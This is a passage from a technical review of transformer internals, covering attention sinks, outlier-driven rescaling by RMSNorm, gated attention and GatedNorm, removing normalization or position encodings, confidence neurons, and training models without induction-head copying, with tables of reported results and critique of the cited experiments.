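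The results also show that a function can be important even when adding a structure for it brings little benefit. The gain from a sink logit fell from 0.0185 to 0.0052 between 10 and 124 million parameters. (The average was higher at 350 million, but it came mostly from one run.) Yet the share of attention that the sink logit absorbed grew from 12% in the smallest model to 54% in the largest. Wang's explanation is that larger ordinary models form better sinks of their own. In ordinary models with 124 million parameters, the first token received 6.0% of the attention and had a value vector 42% as long as those of later tokens. At 350 million, the figures were 11.1% and 36%. The larger model probably used abstention more but benefited less from a dedicated part for it.

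A model with sink logits may still use its first token for another function. Wang found that six layers of gpt-oss-20b, which has sink logits, gave the first token between 9% and 17% of their attention to real tokens. In these layers, the first token's value vector was between 1.1 and 2.9 times the usual length, so attending to it is a poor no-op. This supports the suggestion in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that the model still uses its first token to add a constant vector, though the length alone doesn't show that the vector is constant.

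### Does a gate on values remove the sink?

Bu and colleagues proposed the projection gate before Wang tested it, and they reached a different conclusion about sinks. Guo and colleagues had described a feedback loop in which growing attention to a sink and the sink's shrinking value reinforce each other. Bu and colleagues wanted to break this loop. In their account, the gate does so because the model can close the gate instead of shrinking the value.

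Their argument uses the gradient, the signal that tells training how to change each number. For the value $v_s$ of a sink, it is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_s} = \sum_i a_{is}\left(g_s I + g_s(1-g_s)\, w\, v_s^{\top}\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $I$ is the identity matrix and $w$ is the gate's learned vector. The term $g_s I$ describes the value's effect through its content, and the other term describes its effect through the gate. Both contain $g_s$, so both vanish when the gate closes. Training then has no reason to shrink the value any further, however much attention the token receives.

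A closed projection gate stops the first token from contributing much, so the token's value can keep its ordinary length, but this doesn't require the head to stop attending to the token. This fits Wang's results at 124 million parameters, where the first token still received 7.1% of the attention with a projection gate, slightly more than without one. Its value, measured before the gate, was 1.16 times the usual length, so the length rule from the image experiments would count it as a broadcast even though the gate suppresses most of its contribution.

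Bu and colleagues saw the sink disappear in the copying task that Guo and colleagues had designed. The gated model spread its attention much more evenly, and the start token kept a value of ordinary length. For BERT and OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, they reported perplexity and the size of extreme activations, but not where the attention went. The gate lowered OPT's perplexity from 15.95 to 15.49. It also made the model easier to compress, since rounding its numbers to 8 bits raised perplexity by 0.9, compared with 28 for the ordinary model. These gains are useful, but neither shows that the sink disappeared from a language model.

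The two groups may have tested different gates. In the main text, Bu and colleagues multiply each attended value by its own gate, as Wang does. The appendix formula for models with several heads instead multiplies the current token's head output by a gate computed from that token's values. This is an output gate. In earlier experiments by Sun and colleagues and by Qiu and colleagues, output gates of this general kind removed most sinks.

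The appendix formula would also explain the even attention in the copying task. Whether the head should copy depends only on the current token, so a gate computed from that token has enough information. If each attended value had its own gate, it would be harder to explain how the head could attend evenly and still do nothing, because the gates on ordinary tokens have to stay open in case a later trigger requires the head to copy one of them. Training the same model with each formula would show whether there is a real disagreement.

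## What removal costs with and without a substitute

One way to find out whether a removed structure had a function is to compare three networks: the original, one with the structure suppressed, and one with the structure suppressed and a substitute added. If suppression raises the loss and the substitute lowers it again, the network probably needed something that both the structure and the substitute provide. If suppression doesn't raise the loss, the comparison is mostly inconclusive, because the network may have found its own substitute.

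A simple version of this comparison needs no retraining. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, changed the massive activations of trained language models at the layer where they first appear. They set these values to zero in one test and to their average over 100 other texts in another. The table gives perplexity on WikiText, a standard test set.

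| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,976.89 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Zeroing the values destroyed Llama 2 7B's performance, and replacing them with a constant restored it completely. The model needs these values to be large, but it doesn't seem to use them to carry information about the particular text. Zeroing them in OPT-6.7B did no damage.

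These ablations show what each trained network depends on. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the comparison by retraining. Several of them had also worked on the 2025 gated attention experiments. They argue that very large values work with normalization to reduce other values, and that a network without this mechanism needs another way to reduce them.

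### How one large channel shrinks the others

RMSNorm divides every channel of a vector by the vector's root mean square (RMS), and then multiplies channel $j$ by a learned weight $\lambda_j$:

$$y_j = \lambda_j \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of channels. Because all channels share the same divisor, one large channel makes the others smaller. For example, a vector could have four channels, with a learned weight of 0.01 on the first and 1 on each of the others.

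| Input | RMS | After division | After the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.00 | (1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00) | (0.01, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00) |
| (10, 1, 1, 1) | 5.07 | (1.97, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) | (0.02, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) |
| (100, 1, 1, 1) | 50.01 | (2.00, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) |

After the division, the vector has the same length in every row, but the first channel takes up more and more of it. The small weight then removes most of that channel and leaves a short vector. The network can therefore change one channel to shrink everything the next block receives. Qiu and colleagues call this *outlier-driven rescaling*.

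If the large channel accounts for a share $r$ of the vector's length, the division leaves the other channels $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times as large as they would be if that channel were zero. This factor corresponds to the $1-a_{\text{sink}}$ of an attention sink. If the large channel has weight $\epsilon$ and the others have weight 1, the RMS of the output is

$$\sqrt{(1-r^2) + \epsilon^2 r^2}$$

In the second row of the table, $r$ is 0.985 and the result is 0.17. If $\epsilon$ were 1, the result would be 1 for any $r$, so the large channel shortens the output only when its weight is small. If the other channels have unequal weights, the expression times the largest weight is an upper bound, and Qiu and colleagues prove this form. They found such a small weight in a trained model, where most weights were close to 1 but the weight of the largest channel fell as low as 0.004. An attention sink's short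 value vector has the same effect as this small weight.

Massive activations affect only a few tokens, whereas a *residual sink* is a fixed channel that is unusually large for almost all tokens. Even if that channel has a constant size, the next matrix can't replace RMSNorm's rescaling, because the rescaling still varies with the token's other channels. For example, the inputs (10, 1, 1, 1) and (10, 2, 2, 2) have the same first channel, but RMSNorm turns their other channels into 0.20 and 0.38. With a zero in the first channel, both inputs would give 1.15. A large constant channel therefore preserves some information about the magnitude of the rest of the vector, which RMSNorm would otherwise erase. This may be part of what residual sinks are for, but Qiu and colleagues did not investigate why the rescaling helps.

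Replacing the attention sink doesn't remove the residual sink. Qwen3-Next has gated attention and weaker attention sinks, and its largest activation was only 38.5, yet activations in channel 1572 were consistently larger than in the other channels. Residual sinks also remain in gpt-oss, which has sink logits. Qiu and colleagues report that gpt-oss no longer has attention sinks on real tokens, but other researchers have found some on its first token. Qiu and colleagues averaged their attention maps over all layers, which could hide sinks that form in only some of them. Either way, gates and sink logits inside the attention block can't rescale the input to a feed-forward block, so residual sinks need a different substitute.

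### Suppressing large values, then adding gates

Most of the experiments use models with 2 billion parameters, trained on 120 billion tokens. Qiu and colleagues suppressed large values in three ways:

- Clipping caps every activation in the residual stream at a threshold.
- Dynamic Tanh replaces RMSNorm with $\gamma \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$, applied to each channel separately.
- A sigmoid GLU changes the feed-forward block, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In the usual design, SwiGLU, both factors can become very large, and Sun and colleagues traced massive activations to this multiplication. In the sigmoid version, one factor always stays between 0 and 1.

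They also used two substitutes. One is the output gate on attention. The other, *GatedNorm*, puts a gate after each normalization layer. If $y$ is the output of RMSNorm, the next block receives

$$y' = \sigma\big(W_{\text{up}}\,\text{swish}(W_{\text{down}}\,y)\big) \odot y$$

where $\text{swish}(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$. The matrices pass through a vector of only about 16 numbers, so the gates add just 3.7 million parameters, or roughly 0.2% of the model. Qiu and colleagues narrowed the feed-forward blocks to compensate, which rules out a larger parameter count as the reason for any gain.

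The table gives the final losses. It includes a fourth network, the original with the substitute added, because gates might improve any model.

| Suppression | Gates added | Original | Suppressed | Original with gates | Suppressed with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping at 10 | Attention | 1.964 | Diverged | 1.957 | 1.960 |
| Clipping at 1,000 | Attention | 1.964 | 1.970 | 1.957 | 1.958 |
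| Dynamic Tanh | Attention | 1.964 | 2.216 | 1.957 | 2.041 |
| Dynamic Tanh | Attention and normalization | 1.964 | 2.216 | 1.951 | 1.969 |
| Sigmoid GLU | Attention | 1.964 | 1.975 | 1.957 | 1.955 |
| Sigmoid GLU | Attention and normalization | 1.964 | 1.975 | 1.951 | 1.948 |

Dynamic Tanh shows the largest effect. Without gates, it raised the loss by 0.252 and perplexity by about 29%. (Qiu and colleagues report a gap of 0.259, but they measure it from the gated baseline.) With attention gates in both models, the loss gap was 0.084, and with the second kind of gate added to both, it was 0.018.

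The fourth network makes it unlikely that gates are just a general improvement. Attention gates lowered the original model's loss by 0.007 and the Dynamic Tanh model's by 0.175. Adding the second gate lowered them by a further 0.006 and 0.072, respectively. The gates must be making up for something the Dynamic Tanh model lacks, or for something that goes wrong when it trains.

It's hard to say which, because the models used different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The original model used a rate of 0.0043. The ungated Dynamic Tanh model's training broke down at 0.001 and converged only at 0.0005, the lowest rate Qiu and colleagues tried. With gates, the best rate was 0.002. So part of the 0.252 could come from training slowly, and part of the gates' benefit could come from allowing larger steps. Qiu and colleagues don't report an original model trained at 0.0005,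 which would have separated these effects. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, cutting the ordinary model's learning rate to a quarter raised perplexity from 10.1 to 11.8, or about 0.16 in loss. Their runs were shorter, which probably makes a low rate more harmful, but the effect is large enough to matter here.

Without gates, clipping activations at 10 or 100 made training diverge. At a threshold of 1,000, training finished, but the loss spiked often and ended 0.006 higher. With attention gates, training finished even at a threshold of 10, and the loss rose by only 0.003. Qiu and colleagues conclude that disrupting the rescaling in attention causes most of the instability. That is plausible, but the clipped models all used the original's high learning rate. The results again show that training fails under those settings, but they don't rule out a good network with small activations.

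A network can also keep the function after its activations are clipped. RMSNorm responds only to the ratios between channels, so it gives the same output for (10, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). A network whose activations can't exceed 10 can therefore shrink its ordinary channels and still have one that is much larger than the rest. Residual sinks may be more useful than they seem from how little clipping hurts the gated models.

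The sigmoid GLU went from 0.011 worse than SwiGLU to 0.002 better once both models had attention gates. Qiu and colleagues credit GatedNorm with making the choice of feed-forward block matter less, but the attention gates had already closed the gap, and adding GatedNorm only changed the sigmoid GLU's advantage from 0.002 to 0.003. If the sigmoid GLU's weakness comes from a lack of large values, this suggests that the lack hurts by making attention sinks harder to form rather than by restricting residual sinks.

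Several of these differences are small enough to be noise, and Qiu and colleagues don't report repeated runs. As a rough comparison, Abouzeid (2026), in *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model three times and got a standard deviation of 0.008, though after far less training. The Dynamic Tanh gaps of 0.252 and 0.084 are much larger than that. Gaps of 0.001 to 0.003 are smaller, so they are weak evidence of a real difference.

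Results for another architecture fit less neatly with the claim that removing normalization harms training. When Qiu and colleagues replaced softmax attention with linear attention, which doesn't normalize across tokens, the largest activation fell from 6,000 to 510 and the loss improved from 1.964 to 1.933. But their linear design comes from gated delta networks, which have their own gates. So this model may also have a substitute for normalization, even though Qiu and colleagues classify it as having no rescaling in attention.

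### Moving large values into the weights

With *PreAffine*, Qiu and colleagues tried to move the large values instead of replacing them. They multiply the vector by a learned vector $\lambda'$ before normalization:

$$\text{PreAffine}(x) = \text{RMSNorm}(\lambda' \odot x)$$

If $\lambda'$ is (10, 1, 1, 1), an input of (1, 1, 1, 1) enters RMSNorm as (10, 1, 1, 1). The other channels shrink as before, although the residual stream contains no large value. In the 2-billion-parameter model with attention gates, PreAffine reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 640, and the loss went from 1.957 to 1.954.

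Qiu and colleagues followed this change during training in a larger model, which has 24.6 billion parameters and uses only some of them for each token. With PreAffine, large activations surged during the first tenth of training and then quickly declined. They suggest that $\lambda'$ starts out too small to serve the function of large activations, so the network relies on those activations at first, and their function moves to $\lambda'$ later in the same run as some of its entries grow.

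The decline alone is modest evidence, since large activations also rose and then fell in the model without PreAffine, though more gradually. The final weights are stronger evidence. One entry of $\lambda'$ reached 7.19, while the ordinary RMSNorm weight for the same channel was 0.06. The network was enlarging that channel just before normalization and suppressing it just afterwards, as a residual sink requires. Measuring $\lambda'$ throughout training would show whether it grew as the activations fell.

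With GatedNorm, however, large activations never surged, and the RMSNorm weight furthest from 1 was 0.73. If the gate does the rescaling, the network no longer needs an oversized channel, so it has nothing to suppress after normalization.

A comparison of gate designs supports this interpretation. A large channel shrinks all the others by the same factor, so a gate with a single multiplier per token should be able to replace it. Qiu and colleagues found that such a gate reduced residual sinks about as much as one with a multiplier for each channel, but it left performance close to the baseline, while the per-channel gate clearly improved it. The single multiplier therefore looks like a plain substitute, and the extra gain from GatedNorm probably comes from adjusting channels separately, which a residual sink can't do.

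PreAffine and GatedNorm also behave differently under compression. Qiu and colleagues rounded the weights and activations to 4 bits and averaged the scores on 11 benchmarks.

| Model (all with attention gates) | Before rounding | After rounding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further change | 52.71 | 50.89 | −1.82 |
| PreAffine | 52.99 | 49.84 | −3.15 |
| GatedNorm | 54.79 | 53.43 | −1.36 |

When values are rounded to so few bits, a very large value leaves little precision for the others that share its scale. PreAffine removes such large values from the residual stream, but they reappear inside the normalization step. The PreAffine model scored slightly better than the baseline before rounding, and its disadvantage appeared only after rounding.

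### Why Dynamic Tanh sometimes costs almost nothing

The largest performance loss in this comparison is the most disputed. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dynamic Tanh to replace normalization and found almost no loss in language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, found none at 7 billion. Smaller models tested by other researchers did worse, including Abouzeid's and one in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026).

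| Experiment | Parameters | Training tokens | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* | 64 million | 118 million | +0.678 |
| Abouzeid | 1 billion | 1 billion | +0.318 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 2 billion | 120 billion | +0.252 |
| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion | 100 billion stated, 10 billion by the listed settings | −0.01 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 7 billion | 200 billion | +0.01 |
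| Zhu and colleagues | 70 billion | 200 billion | 0.00 |

The figure for Sun and colleagues is the difference in loss implied by their perplexities of 10.1 and 10.0. If the 7-billion-parameter model's loss had risen as much as that of Qiu and colleagues' model, its perplexity would have been about 13.

The performance penalty shrinks as models grow, so size may explain the different results, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. The amount of data can reverse the result. When trained on only 1 million tokens, the 64-million-parameter model did much better with Dynamic Tanh, with a loss of 6.819 against 9.317, because the ordinary model memorized its training text. That benefit disappears with more data. But the amount of data can't explain why Qiu and colleagues found a large penalty after 120 billion tokens when Sun and colleagues found none after at most 100 billion.

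Learning rate is another possible explanation. Sun and colleagues trained both of their models at 0.0003, less than a tenth of the rate that Qiu and colleagues used for their original model. At that rate, Dynamic Tanh may train without trouble, and the ordinary model may lose any advantage it gets from tolerating larger steps. Abouzeid's results suggest that learning rate isn't the full explanation, because he also trained both models at 0.0003 and still found a gap of 0.318. With Muon, an optimizer that calculates training steps differently, the gap was 0.22.

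Dynamic Tanh also needs careful setup in language models. Zhu and colleagues added a learned multiplier after the first layer of token vectors and adjusted the starting value of $\alpha$. According to the supplement to *Transformers without Normalization* (2025), the best starting values depend on the model's width. At 2,048 channels they were 1.0 before attention blocks and 0.5 elsewhere, and at 4,096 they were 0.8 and 0.2. Abouzeid's model was 2,048 channels wide but started at 0.5 and 0.3. Qiu and colleagues used the same width but don't report their starting values. Zhu and colleagues, who invented the method, may have set it up better.

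Trained with Muon, Abouzeid's model using Derf, a similar function, had a loss 0.97 higher than the RMSNorm model. Lowering the starting value of $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.3 recovered about 80% of that difference, and a running estimate of the typical activation size recovered 84%. This estimate is one number per normalization layer, shared by all tokens, so it can't scale down some tokens more than others. Most of the increase in loss in that case therefore didn't come from removing token-by-token rescaling. If Qiu and colleagues' model had a poorly chosen $\alpha$, their gates might have been compensating for that too.

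Normalization may also have functions unrelated to large values. *SeeDNorm* (2025) points out that RMSNorm adjusts the training signal to the size of its input, which Dynamic Tanh can't do. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) objects that Dynamic Tanh doesn't control how the mean and variance of activations grow from layer to layer. Both papers propose rival designs, but either problem could raise the loss even in a model that didn't need outlier-driven rescaling.

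Attention sinks might also explain some of the disagreement. Dynamic Tanh replaces only the normalization layers, so the models should still have softmax attention and be able to form sinks. Sun and colleagues' model formed more of them than their baseline did, so its attention heads could probably still switch off. Qiu and colleagues treat their Dynamic Tanh model as having no rescaling in attention, but they don't report how many sinks it had. If it didn't form them, perhaps because of its learning rate or starting values, that would explain why attention gates helped it so much. If it had as many as Sun and colleagues' model, the gates must have helped for some other reason.

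## Position signals, normalization, copying heads and planning modules

In most of the attention-sink experiments, researchers added a gate, a sink logit or a register as the substitute. Other experiments remove a structure and add nothing. If the function survives, it must have moved to a part the network already had, which makes its new location harder to find.

### Position encodings

The attention formula has no term for word order. If two earlier tokens swap places, their scores and values swap too, so the weighted average stays the same. Designers usually supply word order with a *position encoding*. Some models add a position vector, either learned or computed from sine waves, to each token's vector. Another method, ALiBi, lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them.

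Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained ordinary language models without any positional encoding. They also trained masked language models, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. The table gives the models' perplexities. The masked models do a different task, so their perplexities can be compared only with each other.

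| Position encoding | Ordinary, 125M parameters | Ordinary, 1.3B parameters | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.15 | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned | 22.04 | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Sine waves | 21.49 | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi | 19.94 | 12.51 | 4.00 |

At 1.3 billion parameters, the ordinary model without an encoding was almost as good as the one with learned encodings. ALiBi's lead was 0.59, down from 2.21 at 125 million parameters. The masked model without an encoding failed completely.

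Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the ordinary models get position from the *causal mask*, the rule that each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The number of available tokens grows by one at each position, and a head can measure it. Suppose that every text opens with the same special token, that a head gives equal scores to all the tokens it can see, and that its value is 1 for the opening token and 0 for the rest. At position $t$, the head outputs

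$$o_t = \frac{1}{t}\cdot 1 + \frac{t-1}{t}\cdot 0 = \frac{1}{t}$$

Attention weights must sum to one, so the first token's share shrinks as the text grows. The output is 0.25 at position 4 and 0.20 at position 5, so later layers can distinguish the two positions. According to *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that a transformer without positional encodings can compute this value.

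In a masked model, every token attends to all $n$ tokens, so the same head outputs $1/n$ at every position. No other head can recover position either, because without a position encoding or a causal mask, identical tokens have identical vectors in every layer. Hidden words normally enter the network as the same placeholder, so such a model has to make the same prediction for every hidden word in a passage.

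Comparing models with and without a causal mask gives good evidence of relocation. Both kinds work with positional encodings, but only the kind with a causal mask works without them. A network therefore seems to need either the encodings or the mask as a source of position. Most of the gating experiments don't establish as much about off switches.

Haviv and colleagues also looked for position information directly by training a *probe*, a small separate network trained to extract information from another network's vectors, to predict each token's position from 0 to 1,023. In the model without encodings, the probe did no better than chance at the first layer. Within four layers it was fairly accurate, and by the middle layers it did about as well as on the model with learned encodings.

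The probe doesn't show that the model uses absolute position. The ALiBi model had the best perplexity but less decodable information about absolute position, so relative distance may matter more. Haviv and colleagues tested whether order matters by shuffling all the tokens before the one to be predicted, and the loss rose from about 4 to about 11. But shuffling usually changes which token comes last, and this affects even a model that otherwise ignores order, because it predicts from the last token's vector. Shuffling everything except the last token would be a cleaner test.

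The substitute also seems less precise than an encoding. The values of $1/t$ at positions 1,000 and 1,001 differ by only a millionth, and the probe's predictions were more accurate near the start of a text than later. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* reports that models without encodings did poorly on a task that requires finding an earlier copy of the current token and giving the token that followed it, even after an extensive search for better training settings. The task depends on identifying exactly which tokens are neighbours.

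Results on long inputs are mixed. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* found that, on inputs longer than those in training, models without positional encodings outperformed models with ALiBi, absolute encodings (a vector added for each position) or rotary encodings (which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position). *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* attributes the absolute encodings' poor performance partly to the test, which used later positions whose encodings had never appeared in training. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) compared models of about 1.1 billion parameters. The model without encodings matched the rotary one up to the training length of 2,048 tokens and degraded less beyond it, though it still failed there.

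The $1/t$ head shows that a causal mask can supply position information, but trained models may compute it in another way. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) proposes that the signal lies in the similarity of nearby tokens' vectors. Some similarity is expected because neighbouring tokens can attend to almost the same earlier tokens. In either case, the causal mask is probably the new source of position information in models without encodings, although it may also supply some of it in models with them.

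### Normalization in GPT-2

Haviv and colleagues trained models without position encodings from the start. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, instead removed normalization from GPT-2 models already trained with it. GPT-2's normalization, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The researchers replaced the standard deviation with a fixed value, its average over many tokens, so every token had the same divisor.

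Replacing all the layers at once broke the models beyond repair. The researchers therefore replaced one at a time and trained the model a little after each step, for 300 to 800 steps in total. This method lies between ablation and retraining. The weights can adjust, but they start from a network that normalization helped to train, so the results don't show whether a model could learn as well without it. (For Dynamic Tanh, the answer seems to depend on the setup.)

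Baroni and colleagues also gave each model the same extra training with normalization left in place, which is the fairest comparison. The table gives losses on the Pile, a collection of varied texts, from which they removed sequences containing tokens that never occurred in the fine-tuning data.

| GPT-2 model | Original | Extra training, normalization kept | Extra training, normalization removed |
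|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Removing normalization raised loss by about 0.06 in the two smaller models and by between 0.01 and 0.02 in the two larger ones. Longer fine-tuning did not eliminate the increase. Baroni and colleagues conclude that normalization can't play a substantial role in language modelling.

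That conclusion is fair for the layers, but the weights took over part of their function. One function of normalization is to give every block inputs of a similar size. In GPT-2 Medium with normalization, the length of the first token's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer, several times the length of the others. In the version without normalization, it stays between about 300 and 500. Because this version produces vectors of similar length, dividing them all by the same number does little harm.

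Baroni and colleagues encouraged this by adding a penalty for differences in size between tokens. They saw the same change in runs without the penalty, but an early version of their method that lacked it worked for GPT-2 Small and failed for larger models. The larger models therefore worked without normalization layers only after they were trained to even out the sizes themselves, which is good evidence that this function moved into the weights.

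Attention sinks mostly survived. The share of heads that passed the 30% threshold fell from 55.3% to 45.3%, while the first token's length changed much more. Sun and colleagues had also found that sinks can persist without massive activations.

The table doesn't show how badly GPT-2 XL without normalization can fail on some text. On the unfiltered Pile, its average loss was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, although the median losses were close, at 1.09 and 1.01. A handful of sequences caused nearly all the difference in the averages, and Baroni and colleagues think the model was wildly overconfident on them. Normalization limits the size of the activations reaching the final layer, however strange the input. The adjusted weights seem to limit it only for text like the fine-tuning data.

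### Neurons that regulate confidence

GPT-2 also lost a mechanism that depended on the division. A few *confidence neurons* in its last feed-forward block write large vectors to the residual stream, but they raise or lower the scores of all possible next tokens by about the same amount. Softmax ignores a constant added to every score, so these neurons would appear to have almost no effect on the model's predictions.

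Confidence neurons work by outlier-driven rescaling in the final normalization layer, where a large vector increases the standard deviation that the layer divides by. If three candidate tokens score 4, 2 and 0, for example, the first has a probability of 87%. When a confidence neuron doubles the standard deviation, the scores become 2, 1 and 0, plus the same constant for each, and the first token's probability drops to 67% while the order of the candidates stays the same.

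Baroni and colleagues replaced the activity of three confidence-regulating neurons in GPT-2 Medium with its average. The loss rose in the original model, rose much less in the model with extra training, and did not change in the model without normalization. The last result confirms how the neurons worked, but it follows almost directly from the mathematics, because a neuron that shifts all the scores equally can't affect the prediction when the divisor is fixed. The result doesn't rule out that another part of the model now regulates confidence.

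The model's predictions are better evidence on that point. Their average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from presumably 0.019 to 0.034. The paper gives the original figure as 0.0019, but with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020. If another part had fully taken over, the model shouldn't have become this overconfident.

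A real loss is therefore the better explanation for these models, with two reservations. First, they were compared with the original GPT-2 Medium, and ordinary extra training also weakened the confidence neurons, so that training may account for some of the overconfidence. Baroni and colleagues suspect additional causes too. Second, a few hundred training steps may be too few for a network to build a replacement. In principle, it could learn to lower its confidence without normalization by subtracting from the leading candidates' scores.

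A simple check would be to correct any general overconfidence by dividing all the scores by one well-chosen constant. Any remaining disadvantage would suggest that the model had lost the ability to adjust its confidence from token to token.

### Training without copying

An *induction head* is an attention head that copies from earlier text. If the text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, the head attends to the earlier "Potter" and makes it more likely as the next word. It relies on a *previous-token head* in an earlier layer, which stores in the vector of "Potter" that "Harry" came before it.

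*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads not only copy but also play a major role in a model's general ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, called *in-context learning*. Part of the evidence was that in-context learning improves at about the same point in training as induction heads form. If the argument is right, a model that never learns to copy should be bad at learning from examples.

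Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by removing the training incentive to copy, without disabling any heads or changing the architecture. They left a token out of the loss whenever it and the token before it had already occurred as a pair in the same text, which excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens. They compared a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way with one trained as usual.

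The method suppressed copying. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued a repeated sequence of random tokens with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for the new model. A control model that skipped the same number of tokens at random reached 93.5%, so the drop in accuracy came from the choice of tokens. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads developed a strong induction pattern at some point in training, compared with only one in the new model.

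The table shows how the fully trained models did on tasks with five examples in the prompt. In the first two tasks the answer appears in the prompt, and in the others the model normally has to produce an answer that isn't there.

| Task | Ordinary training | Copying suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the first of three words | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| Find a person's name in a text | 72.0% | 19.9% |
| Name a country's capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
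| Put a verb in the past tense | 55.3% | 78.2% |
| Form a plural | 63.9% | 76.6% |
| Capitalize a word | 78.2% | 59.0% |
| Judge the sentiment of a passage | 64.6% | 17.4% |
| Average of 34 tasks with new answers | 20.6% | 19.5% |

Performance on copying tasks fell sharply, while the average for the other tasks hardly changed. The low score on sentiment may also reflect copying. When a task has only a few labels, the right one often appears among the examples, so a model can score well by repeating a label from them.

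Şahin and colleagues therefore also tested the models with prompts in which no example had the correct answer. The ordinary model's average fell to 15.1%, while the new model's rose to 22.1%. The new model was significantly better on 26 tasks and worse on two.

This second test is not neutral either. If every example in a sentiment prompt has the wrong label, a model that tends to repeat labels will do worse than one that guesses, and the ordinary model scored only 2.7%. The most informative tasks are those in which excluding the answer makes almost no difference. On the four that depend on word knowledge, such as plurals and past tenses, the ordinary model averaged 30.3% and the other about 40% in both tests. A larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern overall.

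So copying was largely lost, but most of the other abilities survived. Either those abilities moved or they had never depended on induction heads. Şahin and colleagues found that *function-vector heads*, which earlier research had linked to recognizing the task in a prompt, still formed and still mattered for performance. Ordinary models have these heads too, so much of the function was probably there all along. If so, it was a mistake to attribute that function to induction heads.

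Some reorganization did occur, however. Disabling the two strongest previous-token heads in the ordinary model reduced its accuracy on these tasks to almost zero. In the model trained without copying, accuracy declined gradually as the researchers disabled more of these heads, so this model seems to depend less on any particular head for the same tasks.

A stricter version of the method also excluded pairs of tokens that were similar to an earlier pair, which removed 52.5% of the training signal. A model trained this way scored 10.9% on the tasks with new answers, about half the ordinary model's score. It may have scored lower because it copied even less, or because it had less to learn from. This version had no control with the same number of tokens excluded at random.

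The experiment also showed that a standard measure of in-context learning, the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, had mostly been measuring copying. This difference rises suddenly early in training in the ordinary model but never does in the model without copying, which looks like a failure to use context. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that the model could not have copied, the sudden rise disappeared from the ordinary model, and the model without copying did at least as well.

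### When copying moves

Before settling on this method, Şahin and colleagues tried to prevent copying by targeting induction heads directly. In a text of the form "A B C … A", an induction head at the second A attends to B. The researchers first penalized this attention pattern. The pattern weakened, but the models still learned to repeat random sequences, now attending one position further along, to C. An earlier layer had presumably copied the necessary information about A and B into C's vector.

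This is a very clear case of a function moving. The pattern that defines an induction head had largely disappeared, so a researcher who counted such heads would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't copy.

Şahin and colleagues also reset a head's weights to random values whenever its induction pattern became strong. The model formed about three times as many induction heads as usual. They concluded that they had to change the incentive to copy, since a model that still benefits from copying will learn to do it anyway.

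Conversely, the attention pattern can survive after the function has gone. In the model trained without a reward for copying, six of the ten heads with the strongest induction patterns made the correct token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. These heads attend to the right place but lower the probability of the token there, so counting copying heads by attention alone would wrongly include them.

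Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, moved copying deliberately. They gave the model a second output that can point to any earlier token and propose it as the next one. The prediction mixes the two:

$$p(v) = (1-\lambda_t)\, p_{\text{usual}}(v) + \lambda_t\, p_{\text{copy}}(v), \qquad \lambda_t = c_t(1-s_t)$$

The model learns $c_t$, which opens the copying route. The pointer has its own attention sink, which receives a share $s_t$ of its attention. When nothing in the text is worth copying, the factor $1-s_t$ closes the route. The sink's implicit gating is used here to switch a whole output on and off.

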